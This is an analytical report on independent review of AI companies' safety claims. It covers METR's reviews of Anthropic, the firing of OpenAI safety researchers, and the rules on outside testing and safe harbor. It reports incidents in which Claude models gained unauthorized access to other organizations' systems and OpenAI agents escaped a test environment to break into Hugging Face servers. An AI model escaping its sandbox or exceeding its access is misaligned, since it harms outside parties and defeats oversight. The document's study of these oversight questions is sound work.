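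The other two reviews are about the risk that AI will automate research and development. One, which METR (2026) published in May, covers a February report. The latest, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out in November and covers another part of the August report.

| Review | What METR had | Was the risk low? | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
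| October 2025, sabotage | Unredacted drafts, staff interviews | Yes | Parts of the argument |
| March 2026, sabotage | Unredacted report, answers to questions | Yes | How sensitive the alignment tests were |
| May 2026, automated research | The report and other private material | Yes | The evidence did not establish the conclusion |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal report only | Probably | The report could not rule out misalignment |
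| November 2026, automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Yes | Anthropic may already have crossed a warning threshold |

The May review is evidence that METR is not too gentle a reviewer, even though it has agreed five times out of five. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, and that it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. Its agreement therefore rested partly on evidence from outside the report under review, as it should in an independent check.

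In November, METR found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. So Anthropic didn't concede that its August report was wrong about the July models, and the timing alone doesn't show that METR persuaded it.

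### What a reviewer can find that an attacker can't

In its May review, METR found a missing step in Anthropic's argument and a survey that didn't support the conclusion drawn from it, neither of which an attack test can reveal. The survey covered how Anthropic's staff used the model, and METR considered the sample too small and the questions too coarse to show much about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which can matter in a small survey. METR's more serious objection was that Anthropic had considered the danger of AI fully automating research but overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before then.

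Having to show records to an outsider can also expose what a company missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth in August, after coming across an overlooked set of transcripts while gathering material for METR.

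Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no further case of similar severity. METR didn't discover the fourth incident itself, but Anthropic might not have noticed the gap in its first search if it hadn't had to hand over the records.

A reviewer who only reads a report, however, can notice that evidence is missing but can't supply it without access to the models or the company's data. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of a security incident at OpenAI, would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Other scientists could then judge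 the evaluators as well as the companies.

That seems right for misalignment, which has no agreed test. But reviewing a company's existing argument takes fewer resources, and the October review shows that a few people with one document can still find important weaknesses.

### Access on the company's terms

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

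Anthropic's right to redact mattered more than its veto. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, which it could have blocked. In the November assessment of AI acceleration, which it couldn't block, it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That explanation is plausible because the assessment was about how AI speeds up research, but the same reason would justify redacting almost anything interesting in such an assessment.

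METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It used that right to list the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, which they wouldn't know from an ordinary company report. But they can't judge the redacted evidence themselves, and METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so an outside scientist might well have reached a different conclusion.

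Unlike Gujarat's auditors, whom the polluting plants paid, METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for this work, although companies have provided access and free use of their models. But it does depend on their goodwill. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that METR's need for good relations affected the design. A company could drop out without any public announcement, and METR challenged few redactions.

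*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry. Gyges also points out that METR works from a research centre that hosts laboratory employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's critical findings suggest that these ties haven't stopped it from criticising laboratories, but nobody can tell whether a reviewer with fewer ties would have been harsher.

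Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisor, whereas METR can't compel Anthropic to produce a document, delay a release or let METR's team stay.

Anthropic's own governance could create some pressure. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's board, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not. Such a request would at least have come from someone other than the managers whose work was under review.

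### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An evaluator learns a good deal from talking with staff, so it matters what staff may tell it. That question became public in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. News of the dismissals was out by October 2. *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (Tech Times UK, 2026) cites reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organization.

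In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Korbak said that OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the three researchers wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies to make sure AI systems can still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

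OpenAI gives a different account. In a statement on October 9, it said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the case as a dispute over how employees can work with outside evaluators.

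Nothing published so far settles who is right, because OpenAI hasn't said which information it is referring to. The two accounts may not conflict on the facts. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can share more with it than company policy allows, and a company can apply a real policy more strictly to people who have annoyed it.

The researchers also fear that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Employees who don't know what they're allowed to share will probably tell the next evaluator less, and the evaluator won't know what it missed. A written list of what staff may share, agreed with the evaluator beforehand, would protect the company's secrets and make it safer for staff to speak honestly.

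### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests. Companies that sign its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commit to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their most advanced models for risks such as help with weapons or loss of control. There are two exceptions. A company can skip the outside test if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and couldn't appoint any, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

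The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognized way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since August 2, 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, while Meta refused. The duty is to have outsiders test the model, so a company can fulfil it without letting anyone review its overall argument about risk, which is the kind of review METR did.

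California's SB 53, a disclosure law in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they approach "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks". When they release a new model, they must also summarize their risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by reporting that. The disclosure still has some value, because customers and journalists can compare companies, and the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

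Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and the state amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely. Like California's law, the act requires large developers to describe their use of third parties but does not require them to use any. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

SB 53 also protects some employees who report serious dangers, but only if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. An outside evaluator like METR is none of these, so the law would probably not protect a researcher who told METR more than the company allowed, even if the company had invited METR to do the review.

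### Protection for testers nobody invited

Uninvited testers have even less protection. A company's terms of service usually forbid bypassing its safeguards, so a researcher who tries may lose an account or face a lawsuit. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't bind companies, and it is unclear how far it covers someone who tests whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice.

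In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues propose that developers promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if the researchers test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. They argue mainly that the threat of lawsuits or suspension discourages useful research, and that programmes in which companies choose the testers are a poor substitute. Rehberger's uninvited attack on Claude Code's auto mode supports the second point.

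The EU code includes a version of this protection. Signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their models, and they promise no "legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publishing. In return, evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't normally delay publication by more than 30 working days. But companies can set criteria for who gets this access, so the promise may not cover a tester who never applied.

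Companies have reasons to limit outside testing. A criminal can claim to be a researcher, and an early attempt at a jailbreak looks much the same whoever makes it. Account bans are also a safeguard, and OpenAI relies partly on them to prevent biological misuse. They would largely stop working if anyone could avoid a ban by calling their work research.

This objection applies much more to bans than to lawsuits, because a court can look at what a tester did and later published, while a monitoring system has to act within minutes or hours. Lawmakers could therefore protect good-faith testers from legal action without weakening security much, and let companies require registration before exempting anyone from bans. A company that ran the registration itself would have some say over who tests its product, so it would be better for an independent body to run it.
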